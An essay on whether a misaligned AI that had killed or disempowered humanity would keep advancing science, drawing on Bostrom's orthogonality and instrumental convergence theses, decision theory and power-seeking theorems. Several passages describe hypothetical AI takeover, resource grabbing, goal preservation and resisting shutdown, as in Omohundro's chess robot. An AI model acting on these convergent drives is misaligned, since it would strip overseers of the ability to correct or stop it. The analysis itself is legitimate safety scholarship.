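# Whether an AI-controlled civilization would keep advancing science and technology without humans

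## The end of human progress and the end of progress as such

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) call an AI misaligned if the goals it pursues for their own sake conflict with what people want or need. Some of them think that a misaligned AI much more capable than people could displace humanity, either by killing everyone or by leaving the survivors with no say over the future. That would end human progress, but not necessarily science and technology, because a system able to overpower humanity could presumably also run experiments and design machines. Whether it would keep doing so, and for how long, is an open question.

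The likelihood of such a takeover is disputed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who thought it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. We can study what would follow a takeover without settling how likely one is.

The usual example comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Suppose it has converted the whole Earth, and no people are left to need cures or fund universities. Would the AI still run laboratories a thousand years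 later?

An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might keep advancing science and technology, since a stronger alloy or a more efficient way to take a planet apart would mean more paperclips. According to the *Paperclip maximizer* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, the AI would keep inventing better techniques even though it places no value on intelligence for its own sake. But it might also settle on a good factory design within a century and spend the next nine centuries copying it. Menezes (2016) argues in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually* that superintelligences not produced by evolution would eventually stop acting, in which case both research and paperclip production would end.

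### Research, expansion and maintenance

These answers differ partly because an AI civilization could "carry on" in several ways. It could do research, finding new knowledge and techniques. It could expand, applying known techniques to more matter and energy. Or it could maintain what it had already achieved. An AI could do any one of these alone, but human societies usually do all three at once, which makes it easy to mistake an argument that an AI would expand for an argument that it would do research.

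An AI could expand through space without doing further research. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from the material it finds. Bostrom (2012) pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* that once such probes are feasible, an agent would need to build and launch only one successful probe to gradually colonize a large part of the observable universe. Every later probe could use the same design. After a million years, the AI might hold thousands of star systems and know no more engineering than it did at launch. It would not have to maintain those systems either, since the probes could strip each one and move on.

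Research without expansion is also possible. An AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, could learn new mathematics every year on a fixed set of computers. If it expected to finish before the hardware wore out, it could also neglect maintenance. In practice, one of these activities can easily lead to another. In a version of this example that Menezes traces to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the AI converts the entire solar system into a computer to find its proof.

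An AI might have the goal of keeping one particular building standing forever. Once it has dealt with the threats it knows about, it could do nothing but maintenance, replacing worn stones with identical ones by methods it already has, for as long as the supply of stone lasts. Bostrom mentions a rough parallel from biology. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, which it has little further use for.

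Some cases are harder to classify as maintenance or research. Bostrom also considered an AI whose final goal is only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep testing whether they met the specification and acquiring resources for more tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected payoff. Repeating the same inspection with more equipment would be maintenance with some expansion, while designing a better instrument would be research. The goal alone does not determine which the AI would do, and this is often true of the goals discussed in arguments about such civilizations.

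Progress here means new knowledge and new capabilities, whoever holds them. Research produces it, whereas a civilization that doubles its territory with the same machines has only grown. The definition deliberately leaves open whether the new knowledge benefits anyone. Some people would say it does. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the reasoning behind opinions about AI risk, records four speakers who argued that AI could carry Earth-origin life, and a human legacy with it, beyond Earth. Philosophers who think progress must benefit someone may not apply the word to a world with nobody in it, but they can still ask whether research continues there.

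### Why intelligence alone does not settle the matter

Bostrom lists scientific curiosity among the traits we shouldn't simply assume a superintelligence will have, so intelligence alone might not lead an AI to continue research. His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that an agent could in theory have almost any final goal, however clever or dim it was. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system might be unable to hold a very complex goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. But under the thesis, a brilliant AI could have no final goal except to count the grains of sand on one island.

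The thesis is about what is possible, so it does not show that a curious AI is unlikely, and Bostrom accepts that designers could build one deliberately. But if curiosity does not come with intelligence, an AI without it needs some other reason to do research. The obvious candidate is an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal.

Here Bostrom's other thesis comes in. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five:

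- **Self-preservation:** an agent that still exists in the future can still act to bring its goal about.
- **Goal-content integrity** (goal preservation): an agent is more likely to serve its present goals later on if it still has them.
- **Cognitive enhancement:** better reasoning and better information tend to lead to better decisions.
- **Technological perfection:** better technology turns given inputs into valued outputs more efficiently.
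- **Resource acquisition:** matter, energy, space and time are useful for almost any physical project.

These goals do not all support research. Self-preservation and goal preservation are mainly reasons for maintenance, and resource acquisition is a reason for expansion. The case for research rests mainly on cognitive enhancement and technological perfection, and Bostrom qualifies both. In his view, information has instrumental value to an agent only so far as it might improve some decision, and new technology is worth pursuing only if its benefits outweigh the resources needed to develop it, learn to use it and integrate it with existing technology. One could accept the whole thesis and still expect an AI to spread across the galaxy, guard itself carefully and hardly ever invent anything.

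The strength of the thesis also depends on its wording. In a 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher usefully compared convergent goals with what Daniel Dennett called "good tricks" in evolution, such as eyesight, which helps in nearly all environments and has evolved repeatedly in separate lineages. But he described a convergent goal as a likely goal of *all* agents, whereas Bostrom wrote only of *many*. That difference matters a good deal for the paperclip laboratories, because a single AI might govern the whole future, and a tendency among many possible agents does not guarantee that the one that takes over will share it.

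The underlying idea predates Bostrom's paper, as he acknowledges. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in a conference volume in February 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These include drives to model and improve oneself, to protect one's goals from modification, to protect oneself from harm, and to acquire resources and use them efficiently. When he presented the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot resists being switched off because it could then play no more chess. It also has a strong reason to improve its own algorithms, since a gain in efficiency or learning rate would help it for the rest of its future.

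Bostrom kept the idea but dropped the word "drive", which he thought suggested a psychological urge. He observed that people do not have a drive to file tax returns, though filing them is useful for many human purposes. The choice of word matters to the thousand-year question because a drive might persist from habit, whereas an instrumental reason lasts only as long as the thing is useful.

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) calls the convergence thesis foundational to current work on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but notes that empirical evidence about instrumental goals is limited. There is none from a civilization without people, so the thesis is best read as a theoretical argument about what rational agents would have reason to do.

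Bostrom applies the argument most confidently to what he calls a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be one machine or an enormous variety of agents with different aims, provided that a single agency makes the final decisions. In his 2012 paper, Bostrom argued that a superintelligent singleton would have instrumental reason to perfect the technologies that help it shape the world as it prefers, probably including von Neumann probes and some very capable form of manufacturing. The argument gives no reason to expect research that would not help the singleton do this.

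### The two endings in Bostrom's classification of catastrophes

The end of humanity and the end of progress are different events, and the definition of existential risk in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) allows for the difference. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development. The term "Earth-originating intelligent life" covers an AI built on Earth as naturally as it covers people.

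The paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes by their relation to technological maturity. Bostrom defines this as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. The right-hand column below applies his classes to AI civilizations.

| Class | What happens | An AI case that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Intelligent life from Earth ends before technological maturity | The AI kills everyone and later breaks down itself |
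| Permanent stagnation | Intelligent life survives but never reaches maturity | The AI takes over, stops research early and never resumes it |
| Flawed realization | Intelligent life reaches maturity, but in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | The AI keeps inventing until little is left to invent, all for paperclips |
| Subsequent ruination | Intelligent life reaches maturity with good prospects, then permanently loses them | People reach maturity with the help of a well-behaved AI, whose goals later change |

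An AI civilization that keeps inventing therefore belongs under flawed realization, and one that stops short belongs under permanent stagnation. This distinction applies to takeovers in which everybody dies only if "human" in the first class, "human extinction", means more than the biological species. Otherwise, all such takeovers would count as extinction. Bostrom's examples suggest the wider meaning. Under flawed realization, he describes a future in which machine intelligence replaces biological intelligence but the machines lack consciousness, so that civilization is wealthy and highly capable but arguably has nobody to enjoy it. He does not class this future as extinction, even though biological humanity is gone.

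Bostrom considers all four classes catastrophes, including a paperclip civilization with superb physics, so continued invention would not make such a future acceptable to him. The scheme distinguishes kinds of loss, and it also makes the timing of a halt in research important. An AI that permanently stops research at a primitive level has stagnated. An AI that stops after reaching technological maturity has very little left to discover, so calling that stagnation would be misleading. A long pause is also different, since Bostrom's stagnation class requires that maturity never comes. An observer who found no research under way in the thousandth year could not tell from that alone which of these had happened.

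### What the answer depends on

Research will continue only if four conditions hold together, and the convergence thesis directly concerns only the first, which is that the AI has a motive. The AI needs a final goal that further discoveries would serve, or a final goal of discovery itself. It could also lose its motive. Danaher notes that an AI able to pursue its goal with less efficient technology, at significantly lower cost, may have no inclination to perfect anything.

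Other concerns could override an AI's motive to advance science and technology. Bostrom mentions that a singleton unsure of its own stability might hold back from technologies that could help a rebellion, even if they also had good uses. An AI might also have reason to avoid improving itself. Omohundro warned that if a modification subtly changed a system's goals, the system could behave badly by its present standards for the whole of its future. An AI that gave this risk enough weight might settle for its current abilities.

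The AI must also be able to do the work. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would be much better at science and technology than any human, and possibly better than all humans combined. This nearly follows from his definition of superintelligence, which includes scientific creativity. But scientific ability does not by itself provide power stations, chip factories or telescopes, and an AI might conceivably displace humanity without being able to run an industrial economy alone.

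Finally, progress requires something left to discover. Physical law limits what any technology can do, and a mature civilization would by definition be close to those limits in most of what it cared about. If the paperclip AI reached maturity in its first few centuries, it could well have stopped doing research after a thousand years while its factories were still spreading from star to star.

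## How a goal unrelated to knowledge gives an AI reason to do research

A paperclip AI would have no interest in metallurgy for its own sake. It would run a metallurgy laboratory only if it expected the results to change how it made paperclips, and expected the change to be worth more than the laboratory. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a standard measure for this, the value of information:

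**Value of information = expected result of the best choice made after the finding − expected result of the best choice made now**

"Expected" here means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. An AI deciding whether to run a test doesn't yet know what it will find, so it works out its best choice for each possible finding and averages how well those choices would turn out.

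Suppose the AI has a method, A, that makes 100 paperclips from each unit of resource. It has also thought of an untried method, B, that would make either 40 or 140 with equal odds. B would make 90 on average, so without a test the AI picks A and gets 100. If a test would reveal B's true yield, the AI has an even chance of finding that B is good and getting 140, or finding that B is bad and using A to get 100. It therefore expects 120 with the test, so the information is worth 20 paperclips per unit.

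But tests use resources. If the test takes a share *c* of the AI's resources, the AI can expect 120 × (1 − *c*) paperclips per unit it started with. This is more than 100 only if *c* is less than a sixth. The table shows how this limit changes with the quality of the test and the prospects of method B.

| Test | Expected yield after the test | Value of the information | Largest share of resources worth paying |
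|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 120 | 20 | 1/6 |
| Right 80% of the time | 110 | 10 | 1/11 |
| Right 60% of the time | 100 | 0 | Nothing |
| Always right, but B yields 40 or 95 | 100 | 0 | Nothing |

A test is worth nothing to the AI if the result can't change its choice, even if it reveals a lot. A favourable result on the 60% test raises the chance that B is good from 50% to 60%, but B's expected yield is then only 100, no better than A's, so the AI has no reason to run the test. In the last row, the AI would learn B's exact yield and use A anyway.

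Whether a test is worthwhile also depends on the AI's resources. Suppose the perfect test uses 50 units, however many the AI has. An AI with 200 units would make 20,000 paperclips without the test and expect only 18,000 with it, so it shouldn't run the test. An AI with 600 units would make 60,000 without it and expect 66,000 with it. The break-even point is 300 units. This is one way expansion can encourage research, since an AI that controls a solar system could justify experiments that would use too much of a single factory's resources.

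### When the information is free

The case for research is simplest when the research is free, meaning that it uses no time or other resources and gives up no opportunities. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has negative expected value for an agent that meets certain standard assumptions. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, summarize the theorem as the advice to look before you leap if looking is free. The theorem also requires that the observation not affect the facts that determine whether the agent's choice succeeds.

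Good assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility, where utility is a number for how well an outcome meets its goals. He also assumed that it updates its probabilities by the standard rule when it learns something for certain. Write P(*f*) for the probability of a finding *f*, and E(*a* | *f*) for the expected utility of an option *a* given that finding. The theorem is then:

**Σ P(*f*) × max E(*a* | *f*) ≥ max Σ P(*f*) × E(*a* | *f*)**

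Σ means the sum over all possible findings, and "max" means the value of the best available option. On the left, the agent chooses an option separately for each finding, while on the right it has to choose one option for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that learns something can always ignore it and do what it would have done anyway.

Ahmed and Salow compare an agent offered free information to a government that wants to maximize total income. The government can impose one tax regime on all fifty US states, or give each state the regime that works best there. Choosing state by state can't yield less total income than a single regime, and it yields more unless one regime is best everywhere. Similarly, free information has positive value only if at least one possible finding would change what the agent does.

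The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who died in 1930, also proved Good's result, in a note published decades later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Graves extended Good's argument in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* to agents whose evidence is uncertain, as laboratory evidence usually is.

The theorem has exceptions. Bostrom cautions that the model behind it rests on assumptions that often fail in the real world. One is that knowledge has no final value, but an agent might want to know something for its own sake, or have a final goal of not knowing it. Another is that agents are not transparent to each other.

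J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) gives an example in which an agent gives up resources to avoid knowledge because others can read its program. Suppose we have studied an AI's program and predicted, without error, whether it will later give us one paperclip. If we predicted that it would, we have already given it 100. The AI can now give us 90 paperclips to keep our prediction from it. If it hears the prediction, it will see no point in handing over the one paperclip, and we will have foreseen this, so it will end up with nothing. If it stays ignorant, then on one well-known theory of rational choice it will hand over the paperclip, we will have foreseen that, and it will end up with 9. An AI that could commit in advance to handing over the paperclip would end up with 99. After a takeover, an AI with no rivals would probably have nobody reading its program, so this exception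 matters less for the period that concerns us.

Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample requires no predictor. It uses a clock with no markings and one hand, which can point in any of 60 directions. A quick glance tells you where the hand is to within one position either side. If it points at 52, you learn only that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of those are odd, so your evidence favours "odd" even though the position is even, and the reverse happens whenever the hand is at an odd position. Someone sells bets on "odd" and "even" for 60 cents each, and a winning bet pays a dollar. You would buy neither bet without looking, but if you look, you will buy the losing one every time, and you know this in advance.

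Bradley and Steele argue in *Can free evidence be bad?* that the theorem also fails for agents whose beliefs are too imprecise to be expressed as exact probabilities, under the plausible theories of how such agents should choose.

These cases are a real problem for the view that the theorem is a platitude, but they seem too unusual to stop an AI from doing research. The clock example works only because the observer cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance provided, and a machine that logs its instrument readings could usually check. A much more serious limitation is that the theorem covers only "free" evidence, while real experiments use matter, energy and time that could go toward making paperclips. Good's theorem shows that an AI would rarely turn down knowledge it could get without using resources, but it does not show that the AI would build a particle accelerator.

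### Better technology and its costs

Bostrom's argument for technological perfection extends this reasoning to methods of production. An AI limited to certain hardware has reason to want algorithms that run faster on it. An AI that builds things has reason to want faster, more reliable engineering that uses less material and energy. This holds for goals as different as making paperclips and calculating digits of pi, because both require resources that could be used more efficiently.

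Bostrom weighs the gains from switching methods against the resources that switching uses up. Those resources can matter a great deal to an AI that has covered a planet with factories for method A. If switching to B took a tenth of its resources, a good B would yield 126 instead of 140, and a perfect test would be worth 13 instead of 20. If switching took three tenths, even a good B would yield only 98, and the AI would have no reason to test it. A civilization could therefore become so committed to an early technology that research into alternatives was no longer worthwhile, even though better methods existed.

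Bostrom lists several reasons why a singleton, such as an AI with no rivals, might leave a technology undeveloped. It might foresee no use for the technology. Development might take more resources than the benefit justifies, especially if the singleton cares much less about the distant future than about the present. Its final goal might rule out some line of research, or it might have made a binding commitment to avoid that research. It would also have no need to win an arms race, which is often a reason people develop technology.

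The same trade-off applies to intelligence itself. Bostrom uses the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain, to illustrate why an agent might prefer to be less intelligent. While the larva is swimming, information about rocks can change where it settles. Once it is attached, it has much less to decide, and brain tissue takes a lot of energy to maintain. An AI that had settled on its last factory design might turn its laboratories into paperclips for the same reason.

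Bostrom expects an AI to place a very high value on improving its own mind in one special case: when it has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence, because it might then control the whole future. This gives the AI a strong reason to do research during the race for power, but much less reason once it has won.

Bostrom also describes how research might go on long after that. A superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still harvest distant stars and use the material for computers that search for better ways of running the planet. Since resources would keep getting easier to acquire, he thinks this optimization might continue indefinitely, even with steeply declining returns. It would be research only as long as there were better methods left to find, since after that the computers would just be checking old answers.

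### Whether the calculation can replace curiosity

Many human scientists are motivated by curiosity. They don't usually calculate the expected value of an experiment, and important discoveries have come from work that had no obvious use at the time. One might therefore think that an AI would need curiosity to do science well, and that any sufficiently clever AI would make itself curious.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, that an AI could do research without delighting in discovery. It could investigate things whenever it estimates that the information is worth having. They agree that an AI with no interest in learning anything would do badly, and might even die because it never found out a critical fact. But they think the argument for curiosity wrongly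 assumes that an AI must either delight in discovery or be totally indifferent to it.

The difficult cases are discoveries whose benefits nobody could have estimated. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a person who notices an odd patch of dirt, digs it up out of curiosity and finds buried treasure. An AI could not have calculated the treasure's value beforehand, but it could observe that odd things have sometimes turned out to matter. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating strange noises, and of investigating discoloured soil when that takes little effort, and refine the policy as results came in. The textbook formula adds up the benefits of specific answers, but an agent that understands the idea can also estimate how often a whole class of questions leads to something useful.

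This seems right to me as far as it goes.

This reasoning is weaker for entire new sciences. An AI can estimate how often studying an odd patch of soil proves useful because it has many past cases to count, but it has far fewer cases of new sciences, so its estimates of their usefulness could be much too high or much too low.

Human curiosity also has weaknesses, because it evolved long before science and was never tuned to the most useful kinds of learning. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people long found an angry Thor a satisfying explanation of lightning, while students often find the far more useful physics dull. They expect a superintelligence to learn much faster than evolution which questions are worth studying. Even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient way of calculating what to study. They think an AI would most likely seek knowledge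 only as a means to other goals, but allow that training might leave some AIs valuing exploration for its own sake.

They also don't think the pleasure of discovery would tempt an AI without curiosity. They compare it to a drug that delights you whenever you open a car door. You open car doors to get into the car, and the drug wouldn't make you better at buying groceries. It might make you worse, if you spent all day opening and closing the door.

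An AI that does research only as a means to another goal will stop when more research no longer serves that goal. Decision theorists describe a trade-off between exploration (trying options to find out how good they are) and exploitation (using the best one found so far). In the textbook example, a player faces a set of levers that pay out rewards and doesn't have time to pull them all. The best strategy is to try some of them, estimate how much the rewards vary, and then pull a single lever until time runs out.

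Yudkowsky and Soares describe a superintelligence that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, weighted by tastiness, and has to try recipes to learn how good they are. If it had a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind of cheesecake, never eating exactly the same kind twice. Once the expected gain from another recipe became infinitesimal, it would turn the remaining galaxies into the tastiest kind it had found and eat that until the end of time. They don't expect a real superintelligence to have such a simple goal.

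So much exploration makes sense under method B because one galaxy in a billion is only a billionth of the AI's resources. Using it is worthwhile if the result is an improvement of slightly more than one part in a billion. The AI would explore technology just as thoroughly, trying anything with the slightest chance of helping. It would therefore be very advanced by the time it stopped, but it would stop permanently, without caring that a human would find its life boring.

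This outcome occurs only if tastiness stays the same once the AI has learned it and the AI has no preference for variety. If changing conditions kept altering which recipe was best, old findings would lose their value and some exploration would remain worthwhile.

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber treats curiosity as far more central to intelligence. In work going back to the early 1990s, he has proposed giving learning systems an internal reward for what he calls compression progress, which means getting better at describing their observations briefly. If a system finds a pattern that lets it store a 1,000-bit record of observations in 600 bits, it receives a reward of 400. It gets no reward for random noise, which has no pattern to find, or for anything it can already predict perfectly. Such a system would look for whatever it could currently learn most from. If this reward were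 its final goal, it would do research whether or not the findings were useful for anything else.

A method for building curiosity into a machine doesn't show that every intelligent machine must have it. If all advanced intelligence had to work this way, the cheesecake eater could not exist. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Stockfish, which plays chess better than any human without being happy or sad about it. Stockfish shows that great skill at one task is possible without a human-like inner reward, but this is only modest evidence, since it has never had to open up a new field of science.

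Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that an AI might swap its curiosity for a calculation is less convincing. It is plausible if the curiosity is only a habit that serves some other goal. But they also argue that an AI devoted to making titanium cubes would refuse to become a happiness-seeker, because there would then be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI with discovery as a final goal would refuse to give up its curiosity, because it would then discover less. Whether an AI would give up its curiosity therefore depends on whether training produces curiosity as a tool or as a final goal, and nobody has evidence about this from a superintelligence.

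Even curiosity as a final goal might not lead to much science. An AI that wanted only compression progress could generate artificial puzzles with patterns to learn and solve them forever, ignoring the rest of the universe.

### What the formal results show

Instrumental convergence is a claim about many possible goals, so a few examples can't establish it. Several researchers have therefore tried to work out mathematically what follows if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals.

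Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a range of simple environments, most goals make it optimal to keep one's options open. If an agent has to choose between a door that leads to one final state and a door that leads to three, and we have no idea which state it prefers, there is a three in four chance that its favourite is behind the second door. Tarsney notes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that Turner's agents move endlessly through a finite set of states and try to maximize a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less. He thinks such specific assumptions limit how much the theorem can show about goals and situations in general. The theorem also can't show much about research, because an agent with an optimal policy already acts as well as anyone could with full knowledge of how its environment works, so it has no new technique to discover.

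Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires we pick at random from all possible desires. He assumes that we have no reason to expect one possible world to satisfy her better than another, and that knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes the others. Under these assumptions, when Sia has only two options, such as building a laboratory or not building one, she is equally likely to prefer either.

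When Sia has more options or makes a series of choices, Gallow does find some biases. She is more likely to choose options that leave less to chance, at least if our uncertainty about her desires follows a bell curve. She might love or hate an option with one certain outcome, but the value of an option with many possible outcomes tends to average out to something middling, which is seldom the best available. She is also biased towards choices that give her more choices later and, in many decisions, towards keeping her present desires. Gallow finds no such bias towards technological innovation or cognitive enhancement. He thinks the preference for leaving less to chance gives some reason to expect Sia to avoid them, because their results are hard to predict.

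But new technology might give Sia more choices later, which would be a reason to favour developing it. When a commenter on a draft raised a case where these two biases conflict, Gallow replied that he had no idea which would outweigh the other. His results therefore don't settle whether an agent with random desires would favour research.

Gallow also distinguishes between something being useful to an agent and the agent being likely to pursue it, two claims that are often confused. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Thorstad makes a similar distinction in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and it applies to method B as well. Knowing B's yield would be useful to the AI, but the AI won't test B if the test uses up a fifth of what it has.

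Gallow's result depends heavily on his assumption that Sia's desires about different worlds are independent. If she loves a world with a trillion paperclips, we can infer nothing about how she feels about a world with a trillion and one. An agent like that has no general reason to want more efficient factories. Real goals are probably more orderly. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, the case for testing method B is straightforward. But orderly goals can also count against research. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia only wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, and stopping to develop advanced technology would delay the delivery.

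Sharadin raises a different objection in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument assumes that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal, but Sharadin argues that an action can promote a goal only in comparison with some other action. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources would help with almost any goal if the alternative were acquiring none, but an AI would rarely face only those two options. The more worrying claim is that acquiring extreme rather than moderate amounts would help with almost any goal, and that claim is false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

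Sharadin writes about resources, but we can ask the same question about research. Research would help with most goals more than doing nothing would, but it is better than building more factories that use the existing method only if it is likely enough to lead to a better one. Whether it is depends on the goal, the chance of success and the resources the research requires. Sharadin's objection has less force against goals without an upper limit, since someone who wants as much gum as possible would be much better off with the million dollars. He replies that we have no reason to expect most superintelligent agents to have goals that demand extreme resources.

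Of these four results, Tarsney's comes closest to being about research. He considers agents with randomly generated goals who face a series of choices and chance events. Each strategy gives the agent a "lottery", meaning a set of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and some extra ones, and Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. He applies this to information. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can ignore it, so it keeps every lottery it had and may gain new ones. The argument, which he links to Good's theorem, also applies to improvements in reasoning that help an agent get more from the evidence it already has.

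The proof no longer applies once getting the information uses up resources. An AI that spends a tenth of its resources on a laboratory gains some lotteries and gives up others, such as the certainty of putting everything into method A. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve trade-offs like this. He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent would favour, because agents may want different kinds of power. An agent that is happy with most outcomes will mainly want protection against the few terrible ones, so it might research asteroid defence and little else. An agent that dislikes most outcomes will want a better chance of the few good ones, so it might take large risks on research into new physics.

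Tarsney finds instrumental convergence more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome, or nearly any, with certainty or close to it. Most agents would find such power attractive whatever their goals, unless their prospects were already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it were very large. He models AI goals as random because he considers this a reasonable way to represent ignorance about them, without claiming that real systems will have random goals.

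Under Tarsney's definition, an AI has no power over outcomes that it doesn't know how to produce. An AI that had displaced humanity and defeated every rival might still not know how to build a starship, so it would still have power to gain. Research might then be its main way to gain it, so Tarsney's result could apply after a takeover as well as before one. The incentive to do research would weaken as the AI learned more, because an agent that can already bring about nearly any possible outcome has almost no power left to gain.

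## Goals under which research would continue and goals under which it would stop

An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible can benefit from research into better alloys for as long as it has metal left to shape. If it wants exactly 32 paperclips, it could make them within an hour, and its reason to do research is much less obvious. The table groups final goals by kind and gives the most likely behaviour under each, assuming the AI has displaced humanity and knows of no rival.

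| Final goal | Research | Expansion | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible of something | Intense for a long time, then tapering off | As far as it can reach | Whatever production still needs |
| A fixed amount, when acting costs nothing | Possibly endless, for tiny gains in certainty | Possibly endless, to support more checks | Only if the items have to last |
| A fixed amount, when acting costs a little | Little or none | Little or none | Only if the items have to last |
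| The best state of one place | Until better plans and defences run out | Wide, to supply the home planet | Permanent |
| Results soon | Quick projects only | Nearby only | Easily neglected |
| Its own reward over a long future | Mostly into threats to the reward | Wide, for defence | Permanent |
| Its own next reward | None once it controls the reward | None | None |
| Things staying as they are | Mostly into threats | Depends on what counts as a change | Permanent |
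| Being shut down | Only what a secure shutdown requires | None | None |

### As much as possible of something

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) link instrumental convergence specifically to open-ended final goals. They expect any such goal to lead an advanced AI to pursue several instrumental goals, including "curiosity / technological perfection". Making as many paperclips as possible is an open-ended goal because no number is enough, so a better way to make them is always useful.

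The forum post *Prediction* takes this reasoning to an extreme. It argues that an AI that wants as many "squiggles" as possible might make none for millions or even billions of years. Any plan the AI carried out today would be worse than one it could devise after making itself more intelligent, and the extra intelligence would also help against a rival it hadn't yet met. The AI would therefore cover the Earth with computers and put off making squiggles.

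Bostrom points out, however, that an AI that stays at home to think loses material, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries remote regions permanently out of reach. If it lost one part in a billion every year, a discovery that got 1% more paperclips out of each unit of matter would still justify a research phase of almost ten million years. But the AI could expand while it did research and delay only the production of paperclips. It could launch probes with its current designs and radio better ones after them, since radio signals would outrun the probes.

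A commenter on the post objected that intelligence has limited uses, since any AI, however clever, will lose to a human chess master if it gives away enough pieces at the start. The author replied that more computing power always helps with some tasks, such as calculating the digits of pi. A further comment was that an AI with a simple goal would soon research virtually everything that mattered to it and then just go on consuming the universe. The author answered that the AI could never be certain it had no rivals.

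The prediction that research would run out seems right for an AI that maximizes paperclips. The possibility of a rival would keep some research worthwhile, but every computer used to plan for one takes metal that could have become paperclips. At some point the remaining risk would be too small to justify the computer. Even the example of an AI that computes digits of pi supports less research than it seems to, because once the AI has the best algorithm and the best chips, it learns no new technique by producing more digits, although each digit is a fact that nobody knew before.

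### A fixed amount

Bostrom's hypothetical AI with the goal of making 32 paperclips could keep checking them forever if no other action served its goal better, because it would pursue any increase in certainty that it had succeeded, however small.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that it made a mistake, and each inspection finds and corrects 90% of the mistakes that remain. The chance of failure falls to one in 10,000 after the first inspection and one in 100,000 after the second. It never reaches zero, so the AI keeps inspecting forever. The way its software stores probabilities could change this. If it stored its chance of success as an ordinary 64-bit number, the computer would round that chance up to exactly 1 after fourteen inspections, and the AI would see nothing to gain from another. If it stored the chance of failure instead, it could go on far longer.

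The early inspections require no new science, because the AI can repeat them with the same gauge. But the calculation assumes that each inspection can catch what the last one missed, and a faulty gauge would miss the same errors every time. If the AI puts the chance of a faulty gauge at one in a million, then after three inspections a faulty gauge is as likely as all the other possible mistakes combined, and a new way of measuring would help more than a fourth inspection. Later the AI might come to doubt its theory of how metal behaves, or whether the paperclips are real at all. Bostrom mentions that a superintelligent agent may think it quite likely that it lives in a simulation run by another superintelligence. An AI that followed up such doubts would be doing research in measurement and physics, even though its goal involves only 32 paperclips.

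If acting had even a very small downside for the AI, it would eventually stop inspecting. For example, if each inspection were as bad for the AI as a one in a billion chance of failure, only the first six would be worth doing. Using electricity is not a downside for an AI that has no other use for it, so the designers would probably have to write a penalty for acting into the goal.

Designers could also have the AI satisfice, which means accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. An AI that needed only 99% confidence that it had met its paperclip goal would have it before the first inspection. But this rule allows the AI to stop but doesn't require it to. Unless a tie-breaker favours doing less, the AI could still fill the solar system with inspection equipment, since that would also give at least 99% confidence.

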